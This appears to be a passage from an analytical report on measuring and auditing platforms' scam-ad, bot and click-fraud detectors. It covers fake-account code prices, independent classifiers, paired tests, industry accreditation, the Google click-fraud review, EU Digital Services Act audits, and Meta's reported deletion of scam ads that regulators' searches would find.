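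The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the daily price of codes used to verify fake accounts on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) describes the method. The researchers identified seventeen sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a code for a Meta account cost 8 cents on average worldwide, compared with 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 for TikTok and 12 for Amazon. At those prices, codes for a thousand accounts cost about $100. WhatsApp codes cost $1.02 and Telegram codes 89 cents.

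Some of the difference in price comes from factors other than the platforms' defences. Averaged over platforms, a code cost $4.93 in Japan and $0.10 in the UK, mainly because SIM cards are more expensive in Japan and buyers there have to show photo ID. Demand also affects prices, which rose by about 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram in the month before national elections. On both apps, a phone number reveals the account's country, so a local number is worth more.

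The list price also doesn't account for failed attempts. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with codes from one large seller and more than 90% with codes from another. If a buyer had to pay for every attempt, a 10-cent code would cost about 48 cents per working account at the first seller and about 11 cents at the second.

The price of a fake account is a poor guide to how likely a platform is to remove it. In the Riga experiment, a fake X account cost 1.3 cents and X removed 82% of them, while a TikTok account cost 7.2 cents and TikTok removed 4%. X accounts may be cheap because buyers know they won't last. The price of fake engagement fits the removal rates better. A standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers cost the most on X, which removed the largest share of fake engagement, and the least on Bluesky, which removed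 none.

Even two prices for the same platform can be hard to reconcile. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found complete Instagram accounts on sale for less than one cent, roughly a tenth of Cambridge's price for the code alone. An index is therefore most useful for tracking one platform in one country over time. A platform that says it has transformed its defences against fake accounts should be able to show a rising price.

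### Running an independent classifier

Taiwan's government has scanned online advertising for signs of fraud since December 2023. Risky financial and investment ads peaked at 77,484 a week in 2024 and averaged about 388 a week in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). Ads impersonating people or organisations fell from a peak of 38,139 a week to about 670. Comparing a peak week with a monthly average exaggerates the drop, but the drop is so large that a fairer comparison would still show one. Over the same period, Taiwan began fining platforms for unverified scam ads.

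A scanner like this shows a trend only in the scams it can recognise. Scammers who learned which patterns it looks for would disappear from its figures but stay on Facebook. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) also reports Meta's own count of 10.9 million scam ads removed in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, or nearly 90,000 a week. Comparing that with the thousand or so that the scanner now finds each week doesn't show that Meta catches about 99%, because Meta's weekly figure is an average over more than two years and covers every kind of scam.

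Anyone who builds such a tool has to measure its errors. In an earlier announcement, the Ministry of Digital Affairs gave an accuracy of over 93% for software that recognises names and accounts. Accuracy means little for rare events. If 3% of ads are scams, a program that called every ad honest would be 97% accurate. Two other numbers are needed, the share of scams the classifier catches (*s*) and the share of honest ads it wrongly flags (*f*). If the true prevalence is *p*, the classifier will report

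*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If 3% of cases are abusive (*p*), and a detector catches 80% of those (*s*) but also flags 2% of honest cases (*f*), it reports a prevalence of 4.3%, and nearly half of the cases it flags are honest. Researchers who know *s* and *f* can calculate the true prevalence from the reported one. If they don't, a low reported prevalence could be mostly false alarms, while a high one is less likely to be.

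Corrons and colleagues give neither number. They judged ads by the sites they linked to, which are harder for a scammer to disguise than the wording. A small false-alarm rate couldn't explain their 31%, but the 3% of impressions depends more on the classifier's accuracy. They work for Gen, a security company with some interest in reporting a large number.

Checking flagged cases by hand helps if the sample is large enough. *From UI to Code* (2026) introduces a tool that looks for breaches of advertising rules in mobile apps. The paper reports 383 breaches in 2,047 apps that carry Meta's ads, and the ten checked by hand in each category were all genuine. Even if a quarter of the flags in a category were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about one time in twenty. Checking only flagged cases also can't show how many breaches the tool missed.

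Searching ads by keyword is a simpler method. For *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (2025), Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell searched Meta's public Ad Library for phrases typical of eight kinds of scam or misleading offer, such as celebrity names and promises of easy loans, and excluded the legitimate results by hand. They found 634,041 ads shown between September and November 2025, about 70% of them for online gambling. Meta had already removed 62.4% of the ads.

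The 62.4% is an unreliable estimate of Meta's catch rate. The library omits ads that Meta blocked before they ran, which makes the figure too low, and the search misses scams without the chosen phrases, which probably makes it too high. Many of the ads ran for less than a day, so Meta may have removed them after they had already served their purpose. The same problem affects Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026), which found that Meta eventually removed 85.7% of ads for software that makes fake nude images. The variation between categories is more informative. Meta had removed only 4.5% of the ads for subscription traps, which hide the cost of a supposedly free service, so its rules or its detector may barely cover them.

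Researchers who use the Ad Library also depend on the company they are studying. Auer and colleagues had to drop several celebrities from their search terms because text searches returned nothing, although they knew the ads were there. Ads they had already recorded later disappeared.

According to documents that Reuters obtained, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users, including regulators, typed into Meta's ad library to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up, aiming to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that the ads also came off Meta's platforms and that fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. The deletions did protect some people, but if staff remove the ads that outsiders' searches turn up, the outside measurement will fall much further than the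 fraud does. Researchers can guard against this by changing their search terms often and keeping some secret.

### Separating tuning from error

A low catch rate could come from a deliberate choice or from a bad detector. Outsiders can help separate the two by placing identical violating ads, along with harmless ads that look similar, from accounts worth different amounts to the operator. If the operator raises the blocking threshold for some accounts, it blocks fewer of their ads of both types. If the detector is simply bad at reading some customers' ads, it misses more violating ads and also blocks more harmless ones. The table uses invented results for 200 ads of each type.

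| Accounts that run the ads | Scam ads blocked | Harmless lookalikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 | 20 |
| High-spending, same detector with a higher threshold | 100 | 4 |
| High-spending, detector reads their ads badly | 100 | 50 |

Without the harmless ads, the last two rows would look the same. The number of ads also matters. The margin of error on the difference in block rates is about nine percentage points with 200 scam ads from each type of account, and about forty with ten.

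Treating the two accounts differently may be reasonable, because a customer with a clean five-year record is less likely to be a scammer. A fair test uses ads that break the rules no matter who runs them, and runs them from accounts that are similar in age and record but differ in spending. Few researchers can afford to build up a high-spending account, though Horwitz found that they can rent a protected one.

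Nobody has published a paired test on this scale, but smaller comparisons exist. *Pay-to-Play* (2025), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, identified more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved in a year, and reported that Meta removed identical material when ordinary users posted it. Software that could recognise the images therefore existed, but the comparison doesn't show whether Meta failed to apply it properly to paid ads or decided not to.

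In another comparison, a reporter submitted the same ad for a 10% weekly return in Britain, where Meta risks no penalty for scam ads, and in Australia, where fines can reach A$50 million (Reuters, *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain*). Both times the reporter left unticked the box that declares a financial ad. The ad ran in Britain, but in Australia Meta blocked it and asked for proof that the regulator had authorised the advertiser. Meta credited improvements to its checks in Australia, without describing them. Its British policy has also required authorisation since 2022, so Meta seems to have had a working filter for a rule it claimed to apply in both countries. One ad in each country is thin evidence, but the test is simple, and anyone with legal advice could repeat it fifty times.

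Outsiders can also check how an operator handles abuse it already knows about, since a weak detector doesn't excuse a failure to act on it. In one week of November 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority counted 1,052 ads on Meta's platforms from unauthorised advertisers of currency trading and similar products. It had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of those ads to Meta. Meta told Reuters that it acts on the vast majority of reports within days. Auer and colleagues found new ads appearing under the same page identity after Meta had marked the account as disabled.

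Platforms often leave up suspect ads after outsiders report them. Consumer groups in 27 countries reported nearly 900 such ads to Meta, TikTok and Google from December 2025 to March 2026, and the companies took down 27%, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. Platforms seem to act more on reports from groups with official status. Meta removed 26,255 pages after reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that EU law recognises as a "trusted flagger" (SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026)). The group estimates that those pages had run about 5.9 million ads. When an operator fails to act on a report, that suggests tolerance or neglect, and its records would show which.

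Some evidence of tuning is available only from inside. A paired test can show that high spenders get more lenient treatment, but the rule behind it, such as Meta's separate strike limits for small and large advertisers, is in company documents. Finding out whether engineers built a filter and left it off requires the source code, as in the lawsuit over Meta's Potential Reach. Outsiders might see faint signs of a revenue guardrail if enforcement slackened towards the end of each budget period, but they couldn't be sure of the cause because scams also vary with the season.

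Outsiders usually need the operator's records to prove motive, too. Even if otherwise identical accounts get more lenient treatment the more they spend, the operator can argue that wrongly banning a large business does more damage than wrongly banning a small one. Planting more ads can't settle whether that was the reason for the rule, but a message stating the reason can.

### Legal and ethical limits on testing

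Planting a scam risks creating victims. Horwitz had lawyers clear his ads, limited the text to a question about returns, and told everyone who replied that he was a reporter. One of them was a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". The reporter who tested Britain and Australia pulled the British ad soon after Meta approved it, which protected viewers but left it unknown how far the ad would have spread. Neither approach would be acceptable for material that does harm as soon as anyone sees it, so outsiders can't test detectors for the worst kinds of abuse this way.

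Buying fake engagement for a test pays the people who sell it. The ten payments in the Riga experiment came to about $230, far less than the $265,000 that one Russia-based seller received in two years. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues warn that Russia-based sellers who keep their money at major cryptocurrency exchanges may raise problems under EU sanctions. They could trace only four of the ten payments from end to end. Using non-political posts avoids distorting a real debate, but it doesn't show whether platforms would catch the same bots promoting a candidate.

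Tests can also defraud advertisers. A researcher who loads and clicks ads to check whether an app follows the rules creates the invalid traffic that other detectors are meant to stop, and an advertiser may pay for it. *From UI to Code* addresses this by running its tests under Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws and had authorised the team to look for abuse. This protected the researchers, but it meant getting permission from the company whose platform they were testing. Researchers without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Adalytics was sued even though it planted no test cases.

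## Can audits and accreditation expose a detector tuned to suit its owner?

An auditor can ask for records that outsiders never see, such as those explaining why the operator chose a threshold or forecasting what a stricter one would cost. What the auditor receives depends on the terms of the audit. Three kinds of audit have covered abuse detectors: accreditation by an industry body, expert review under a lawsuit settlement, and a yearly audit required by law.

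| | Media Rating Council accreditation | Expert review of Google's click filters, 2006 | Yearly audit under the EU's Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The audited company | Google and the advertisers suing it hired the expert together | The platform |
| Who sets the scope? | The company picks the products, and the council's standards set the tests | The settlement | The law |
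| What does the auditor see? | Methods, controls and the evidence for each rule | Documents, demonstrations and staff that Google made available | All relevant data, plus answers to questions |
| Does the auditor examine thresholds and revenue? | Thresholds, but the standard doesn't ask about their effect on revenue | Both, partly through interviews | The law doesn't ask for it, but the auditor may |
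| What does the public get? | The standard and the result | The full report, without Google's figures | The report, without confidential passages |

### What an accredited detector has passed

In the 1960s a committee of the US Congress investigated broadcast ratings and concluded that the industry should police itself with independent audits. The industry responded by founding the body that became the Media Rating Council, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. Accounting firms carry out the audits, and the council's members vote on the results (Media Rating Council's *Benefits of Membership*). The members include broadcasters, publishers, advertisers and agencies. This mix is a safeguard because buyers and sellers of advertising want different errors corrected.

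The audited company pays for the audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also chooses which products to submit, and accreditation covers only those products in the settings the auditors examined. For example, according to a letter from the council published in Adalytics' *Responses to inquiries with the Media Rating Council*, the council accredits Google's own measurement of TrueView, its skippable video ads, only for ads that play within a video stream and only in one of Google's reports.

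Firms can hold accreditation while critics find failures in their products. When Adalytics published its bot study in March 2025, DoubleVerify was accredited for both its pre-bid filter and its post-bid checks. It had also earned the "Certified Against Fraud" seal of the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), another industry body, every year since the programme began. Integral Ad Science and HUMAN also hold accreditations, but the council had not audited the Integral Ad Science tool that Adalytics tested.

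An ad can reach a bot without breaching either body's rules. TAG's guidelines, as quoted by DoubleVerify, let a company remove bots before or after the sale, provided it filters every transaction. The council requires only the check after the sale. TAG's other criteria include using public lists of authorised ad sellers, which a company could do whatever its detector's threshold.

The Media Rating Council's 2020 standard on invalid traffic is more demanding. A company must keep evidence for every detection rule until at least a year after changing or retiring it, and must test and approve each change before using it. It needs a quality office that is independent of its sales staff and senior enough to change policy. It must also report how often it had enough information to judge an ad. If it could judge only 85 of 100 ads, it can't count the other 15 as valid. This removes one easy way to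 tune a detector, which is to collect less information and treat doubtful visitors as people.

The standard requires companies to assess who else in the chain of sale benefits from invalid traffic, and to consider whether a prospective partner's business would work without a significant amount of it. But it doesn't require a company to record how changing its own threshold would affect its revenue. A company that loosened a filter could give the auditor good evidence about false positives without mentioning the effect on revenue.

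Filters that a company decides not to introduce are harder still to audit. The standard calls for evidence that supports the rules in use, so an auditor may have nothing to check when managers reject a proposed filter because of its cost.

Other provisions leave room for leniency:

- Only the detection of general invalid traffic is compulsory. The council strongly encourages companies to look for disguised bots but does not usually require it, and it forbids them to label the traffic that remains "human".
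- An error generally counts as material only if it reaches 5% of the reported activity. In a campaign of 100 million ads, a detector could miss 4 million bot impressions, worth $20,000 at $5 per thousand, without crossing that line. Companies are supposed to have controls that catch smaller errors, and auditors can agree a lower limit for very large campaigns.
- A company that discovers a kind of bot it has been missing must recheck its past data, but often only for the previous 14 days. If it had put off an expensive filter for two years, it would have to correct only a small part of the error.

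The public can read the standard but not the audit reports, which stay confidential among the Media Rating Council's members, the accounting firm and the audited company, according to the council's *Audit and Accreditation Process*. So an advertiser outside the council learns that a product passed, but not how narrowly.

The council's strongest sanction is to withhold or suspend accreditation. In 2004 it refused to accredit Nielsen's new meters for local television audiences, but Nielsen introduced them in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago anyway. In 2021 the council found that Nielsen had been undercounting national viewing, by an estimated 2% to 6% among adults aged 18 to 49, and suspended its accreditation. That case shows the system can catch a costly error. But the television networks that lost revenue from the undercount were well organised and had a reason to press for a correction.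 People who lose money to scam ads have no comparable representation on the council.

### The expert who examined Google's filters

Google's 2006 click-fraud settlement let an outside expert examine the company's detection system, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. A judge still had to approve the settlement. The expert, Alexander Tuzhilin, was a professor of information systems at New York University who had once consulted for Click Forensics on click-fraud detection.

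*The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* describes Tuzhilin's three visits to Google's campus. He interviewed more than a dozen members of the team responsible for invalid clicks, read internal documents and watched staff investigate suspicious cases. He concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable".

He could not calculate how many invalid clicks the filters missed, because Google had never built a sample of clicks that it knew to be valid or invalid. The team told him that an unbiased sample would be extremely difficult to obtain. Tuzhilin thought it was possible, but accepted the decision not to try as reasonable. He relied on indirect evidence instead, and much of it is weak:

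- New filters caught few clicks that older ones had missed. For one recent filter, only 2% to 3% of the clicks it could identify were new catches. This could mean that little fraud was left, or that engineers kept designing filters for the kinds of fraud they already knew.
- Advertisers' complaints had risen sharply since late 2004, but refunds had not. Tuzhilin considered whether Google had become stingier and rejected the idea because the investigators he watched were careful professionals. He didn't test it by having someone else decide a sample of the complaints.
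- Advertisers got about as many sales or other useful actions per dollar from ads on partner sites as from ads on Google's own site, although fraud was more common on partner sites. This is better evidence, because it partly depends on what happened on advertisers' websites. But Google also had mechanisms that automatically lowered prices when clicks looked poor. If half the clicks were fake and the price halved, sales per dollar would stay the same, even if the filters had caught nothing.

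Tuzhilin wrote that the evidence was "simply not hard enough for me" as a scientist to conclude that the filters removed most invalid clicks. His finding of reasonableness was a judgement about effort and competence, and he had only moderate confidence in the results.

He did examine who chose the thresholds, and found that engineers set them without input from the finance or business departments, with two exceptions.

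In one case, Google had blocked an internet address because of suspicious clicks, and a business unit asked the team to investigate again because an important customer used it. The unit wanted the block lifted if the team found nothing wrong. Tuzhilin thought Google had acted reasonably. One such request is innocent enough, but he doesn't report whether less important customers could get a second investigation as easily.

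The other exception involved double-clicks. Some people click twice out of habit, and the second click gives the advertiser no new information. Google had ignored third and later clicks since it began charging by the click in February 2002, but it charged for the second one until March 2005. Managers discussed the cost before making the change, which reduced revenue by a "noticeable" amount. Tuzhilin considered the second click invalid and could not see why Google had taken so long to stop charging for it.

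Tuzhilin's audit found a definition that had earned the operator money for three years, but he did not establish why it lasted. He does not give the amount, or say whether anyone had proposed the change earlier and been refused. One difficulty was that nobody he could interview had worked on click fraud in 2002, so his account of the early years rests mainly on what later staff had heard. A rule like the Media Rating Council's, which makes companies keep the evidence for each filter, would have helped.

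Tuzhilin also argued that it made no business sense for Google to keep money from invalid clicks, because losing advertisers' trust would cost far more. But that was presumably just as true from 2002 to 2005, when Google charged for double-clicks.

The law professor Eric Goldman raised a different objection in *Google Click Fraud Report* (2006). He argued that both sides needed a favourable report, because a bad one might have derailed the settlement that would end Google's liability and pay the advertisers' lawyers. He did not accuse Tuzhilin of bias, but was sure that the parties had chosen him with this outcome in mind. He also doubted that leaving thresholds to engineers removes the financial pressure, since engineers own stock options and know how their decisions affect the share price. The same doubt applies equally to the independent quality office that the Media Rating Council requires.

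Goldman wanted Google to search its old records and refund the earlier double-clicks, because advertisers could not identify them from their own reports.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger powers. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or have recently sold that company other services related to the subject of the audit.

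The audit covers these platforms' duties under the law. Among other things, they must assess the risk that their services spread illegal content, which can include fraudulent ads, and consider how fake accounts and automated use add to that risk. They must also take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justifies not doing so. The platform must eventually publish this report and the audit report, but may remove confidential information.

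An auditor with these powers could ask Meta for its revenue guardrails and for every forecast of what a lower ban threshold would cost, but Article 37 doesn't require it to ask. An auditor could check that a platform had assessed the risk of scam ads, had a detector and employed reviewers, and call the measures reasonable without learning of any guardrail. The auditor also has a commercial reason not to press too hard, since the platform chooses its auditor and can choose another next year.

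The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's scam-ad risk has barely changed, even though Facebook and Instagram have been subject to the audit requirement since 2023. If the finding stands, the audits did not get Meta to solve the problem. The auditors may have missed it, or Meta may not have acted on what they reported.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems used for purposes it lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list does not include detecting scam ads, bots, fake accounts or fake plays, and its entry on credit scoring explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A detector could still face these duties if its operator used it for a listed purpose. For example, a delivery company that used a fraud score to dismiss couriers might be covered, because the list includes AI that makes decisions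 about ending work relationships.

The Act's labelling rules, which led OpenAI to release its text watermark in Europe, apply to companies that generate content. They don't require social networks or music services to look for abuse, or to do so effectively.

The exclusion matters because makers of high-risk systems must document what the system is designed to optimise for, the reasons for the main design choices and the relevant changes over the system's lifetime. An auditor looking for tuning would want the same information. Even without the exclusion, the Act would not require a revenue forecast, and it mainly addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Losing money to a scam that the detector missed is hard to classify as any of these.

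### An audit that could find tuning

A better audit would need a history of decisions with their revenue forecasts, outcomes broken down by customer value, and a random sample that independent reviewers have relabelled.

The history should cover every proposed change to a definition, threshold, exemption or penalty, including those that managers rejected. For each proposal, the auditor needs the forecast of how much more abuse it would stop, how many honest customers it would ban and how much revenue it would lose. The forecast should split the lost revenue between abusers and honest customers, because only the loss of honest customers is a legitimate reason for caution. The table shows four hypothetical proposals for a platform's ad detector.

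| Proposal | Extra scammers banned | Honest advertisers wrongly banned | Revenue lost from scammers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | $0.2 million | Approved |
| B | 400 | 20 | $8 million | Rejected |
| C | 150 | 30 | $0.1 million | Approved |
| D | 900 | 30 | $12 million | Rejected |

Fear of wrongful bans can't explain these decisions. Proposals A and B are equally accurate, and managers rejected the one that cost more. They also approved C, which bans one honest advertiser for every five scammers, and rejected D, which bans one for every thirty. Four proposals are too few to rule out other causes, such as engineering costs, so the auditor would want dozens, along with the messages in which managers explained their decisions. Such a record would have included the anti-scam measures that Meta shelved after promising tests.

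The auditor could group all advertisers that the detector scored between 80% and 90% by how much they spend. If the operator treats large and small customers alike, it should ban a similar share of each group and act about as quickly. This comparison can mislead if a score of 85% means something different for large customers, perhaps because the detector often misjudges businesses that run thousands of ads. To check whether cases like the one Tuzhilin found are rare, the auditor could review a log of requests from sales staff to restore a customer.

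The relabelled sample can check for that. The auditor, not the operator, would draw cases at random from everything on the service, including the accounts and ads that the operator leaves out of its own counts. Reviewers who don't know the detector's score or the customer's spending would judge each case twice, once under the operator's rules and once under the law or a plain definition of fraud. Comparing the operator's decisions with the judgements under its own rules shows the detector's errors. The difference between the two judgements shows how much abuse the operator's rules leave out, as with the ads that Singapore's police reported to Meta.

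Twitter's quarterly spam review shows that an operator can label samples regularly. The method works less well for clicks and plays, which carry little evidence of intent. Tuzhilin noted that Google sees a person's clicks across many sites, while an advertiser sees what the person does after arriving, so each has only part of the evidence. An auditor with both sets of records could label clicks more reliably and plant fake clicks where the records aren't enough.

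The operator could still pay for such an audit, as long as a regulator chose the auditor and set the scope. The auditor could publish overall error rates and the number of proposals that managers rejected to avoid losing revenue from abusers, without revealing the detection rules.

Managers who know that an auditor will read their forecasts may stop writing them down. A permanent monitor, which Rhode Island wants a court to impose on Meta, would make that harder by watching decisions as managers make them. A yearly auditor would rely more on the sample and the comparison between customers. These checks could still reveal that the operator goes easier on abusers who spend more, but it would be harder to prove that money was the reason without the forecasts.

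## Which published figures are informative, and how can they be gamed?

Few people will ever read an auditor's evidence, so regulators, journalists and users mostly have to judge a detector by the figures the operator publishes. An operator can improve those figures much faster than it reduces abuse, as Meta's staff did in Japan in 2024.

### How Meta cleaned up its Ad Library

Japanese regulators, upset by fake investment schemes and AI-generated celebrity endorsements, searched Meta's public Ad Library to see how many scam ads the company was running. Meta's staff called this a "simple test" of its work against scams, according to a Reuters report of December 31, 2025, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). Meta's staff feared that Japan would make the company verify every advertiser's identity, which would reduce its revenue.

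Staff repeated the searches that regulators were likely to run and deleted the scam ads they found, to manage what they called the "prevalence perception" of scams. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and in the last four days they found none. Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator, told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rules, though Reuters did not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

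Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If staff delete only those 1,000, the same searches will find nothing, but 90% of the ads will still be running.

Stone told Reuters that the deletions were not misleading because the ads also came off Meta's platforms. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. That would hold if staff had chosen their searches at random, but they chose the ones they expected regulators to run. Sandeep Abraham, a fraud investigator who left Meta in 2023, called the practice "regulatory theater".

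Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled keyword lists for each country to mimic the searches regulators might run. After a March 2025 conference on scams in London, a project manager noted "a drastic shift in tone" and wrote that people had rarely criticised Meta, unlike at earlier events.

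Managers also proposed removing keyword search from the library. Meta kept it because it feared regulators' reaction, and Stone said the company is not considering removal. But searches now show only active ads by default, which hides scams that Meta has already blocked. Meta's systems also re-check every ad that turns up in a search and remove any violations they missed.

The second change helps users but makes the library less useful for measuring scams, because searching for scam ads now causes Meta to remove them. A researcher who repeats a search a week later may find fewer scams even if nothing else on the platform has changed. Researchers could detect this effect by comparing search terms they had used before with new ones. If scams fell by 90% under the old terms and by 10% under the new ones, most of the apparent improvement under the old terms would be due to the searches.

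Victim counts are harder for a platform to manipulate. Social media investment scams in Japan fell to 483 cases in September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026). Such counts leave out victims who never report the scam, and they don't show which platform's detector failed. In November 2026, Japan's communications ministry was still questioning Meta, Google, TikTok, X and LY Corporation about ads impersonating celebrities.

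### Why removals and user reports reveal little about misses

Meta's best-known figure for its work against scams is that it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta calculates the percentage by dividing the scam ads it removed before a report by all the scam ads it removed, so ads it never removed are in neither number. The table shows three possible totals for the scam ads that got through.

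| Scam ads never removed | Share of removals made before a report | Share of all scam ads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 92% | 99% |
| 159 million | 92% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 92% | 14% |

The 92% can also include ads that people saw before Meta removed them. An ad could run for days and cost hundreds of people money, and Meta would still count it if it removed the ad before anyone reported it.

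Meta could raise the share of its scam ad removals that happen before a user report by making ads harder to report. The published share was 92%, and the other 8% comes to about 12.7 million ads. If users had reported only half of these and the other 6.4 million had stayed up, the published figure would have risen to 96%.

It's also unclear what Meta counts as a report. According to SecurityBrief UK, Debunk.org estimates that its reports led Meta to remove about 5.9 million ads in 2025. That would be nearly half of all the ads Meta removed worldwide after a report, a large share for one small organisation. Debunk.org's estimate may be too high, or Meta may have counted many of these ads as ones it found itself because the group had reported the pages behind them rather than each ad.

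A total number of removals is no better, because it rises when scammers submit more ads. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to store for later use. Removing them was sensible, but they add as much to the total as 575,000 accounts that were defrauding people. Meta acknowledges in the same report that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

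Comparing companies' totals can be just as misleading. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and Casey Newton of Platformer took Meta's 134 million removals as some evidence that Meta was doing worse than its peers. Indicator repeated the comparison. Google may have a better detector, but it may also sell more ads, attract more scammers or count copies of an ad separately. Meta's figure also covered less than a full year.

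Meta also cites a fall in the number of users reporting scam ads. In November 2025, Stone said it had fallen 58% over 18 months. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), published in December, reported a fall of more than 50% over 15 months, and in late December Stone gave 50% over the past year. All three figures can be true, but each is measured from a different month, and a company can choose a starting month when reports were unusually high.

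The number of reports is the number of times people see a scam ad, multiplied by the share of those views in which they recognise the scam, multiplied by the share of recognised scams they report. If people recognise the scam in 10 million of 100 million views and report 1% of those, Meta gets 100,000 reports. That falls to 50,000 if Meta halves the views, but also if scam ads become convincing enough that people recognise half as many, or if people report half as often.

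Meta's users had reasons not to report scams. Its staff estimated that the company dismissed nearly all valid reports of scam messages in 2023. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's tools for reporting illegal content required several steps and used designs that might discourage people, according to the American Society of International Law. The Commission now wants Meta to let users easily report large numbers of suspected scam ads. If Meta complies, reports will probably rise, even if the number of scams falls.

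### Which figures would show what remains?

Prevalence measures how much violating content users still see, and Meta already publishes it for some kinds of content. On Facebook, adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. A count of removals could not have shown that rise, because removals might go up or down when users see more violent content.

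No platform had published such a figure for scams as of November 2025. Meta promised fuller data in March 2026, but the data did not appear among the key findings of its next report, which covered the first half of 2026. The European Commission estimates that millions of scam ads on Meta's platforms generated billions of impressions in the EU. Meta can't edit that estimate, but nobody can calculate prevalence from it without the total number of impressions.

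An operator can game prevalence through its definitions and its reviewers. Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta said that changes to reviewers' training had affected how they labelled the samples. A change in training could also lower a figure. In a report that included an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, Meta (2022) stated that it sometimes changes how it defines and measures enforcement, and that the effects appear only from the period of the change. Accurate figures for two consecutive years may therefore not be comparable.

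Meta plans to use AI to measure prevalence as well. This could make larger samples affordable, but if the measuring system resembles the detector, it will tend to miss the same scams, and the published prevalence will be too low. Human reviewers would have to check part of the sample.

Revenue by risk band would show what an operator earns from customers it already suspects. The table gives invented figures for a platform that earns $1 billion a quarter and bans advertisers that score 95% or more. In this example, reviewers have checked a random sample from each band.

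| Fraud score | Revenue | Share from scams | Revenue from scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | $900 million | 1% | $9 million |
| 20% to 50% | $50 million | 30% | $15 million |
| 50% to 80% | $30 million | 60% | $18 million |
| 80% to 95% | $20 million | 90% | $18 million |

Scams bring in $60 million, or 6% of revenue. Lowering the detector's threshold to 80% would cost the platform up to $20 million, only $2 million of it from honest advertisers. A platform could try to hide this by retraining its detector to give lower scores, but the share of scams in the lower score bands would then rise.

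Meta's staff have made estimates of this kind, including one of $7 billion a year from higher-risk scam ads. At a briefing in March 2026, a reporter asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracks revenue from ads that it later identifies as scams. He gave no figure and called the 10% estimate misleading, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. If Meta published a table like the one above, readers could see how misleading the estimate was.

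For ad fraud, the most useful total is how much the seller refunds to advertisers. A low figure could mean that there was little fraud or that the seller refused most claims, so the seller would also need to publish how much advertisers claimed. For scam ads, the equivalent is how much the platform returns to victims, because a refund to the advertiser would go to the scammer.

An advertiser can check a seller's refunds if it gets a record of each impression that includes the time, page, user agent, price and detector's verdict. It can compare these records with public lists of bots and with its own sales. Only some advertisers get records this detailed, and sellers can weaken the check by leaving out the user agent or giving full records only to their largest customers.

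### What the law makes operators disclose

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable repository of their ads. Each ad must stay there while it runs and for a year afterwards, along with its content, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. A scammer's ad should therefore leave a record even if it ran for only an hour.

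Ads that the platform removes because they are illegal or break its rules are an exception. The platform must leave out the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer, and give the reason for the removal instead. This stops a repository from repeating a scammer's message, but researchers can then only count the removed ads and their reach. To check whether the ads were scams or whether the same advertiser keeps coming back, they have to copy the ads before the platform removes them.

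Article 40 lets researchers who qualify ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, a national regulator must first approve the researchers, who have to be independent of commercial interests and study risks to the EU. Access to internal data opened in October 2025 and could give a university team a random sample of the ads a platform showed, along with their fraud scores. The platform can object if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

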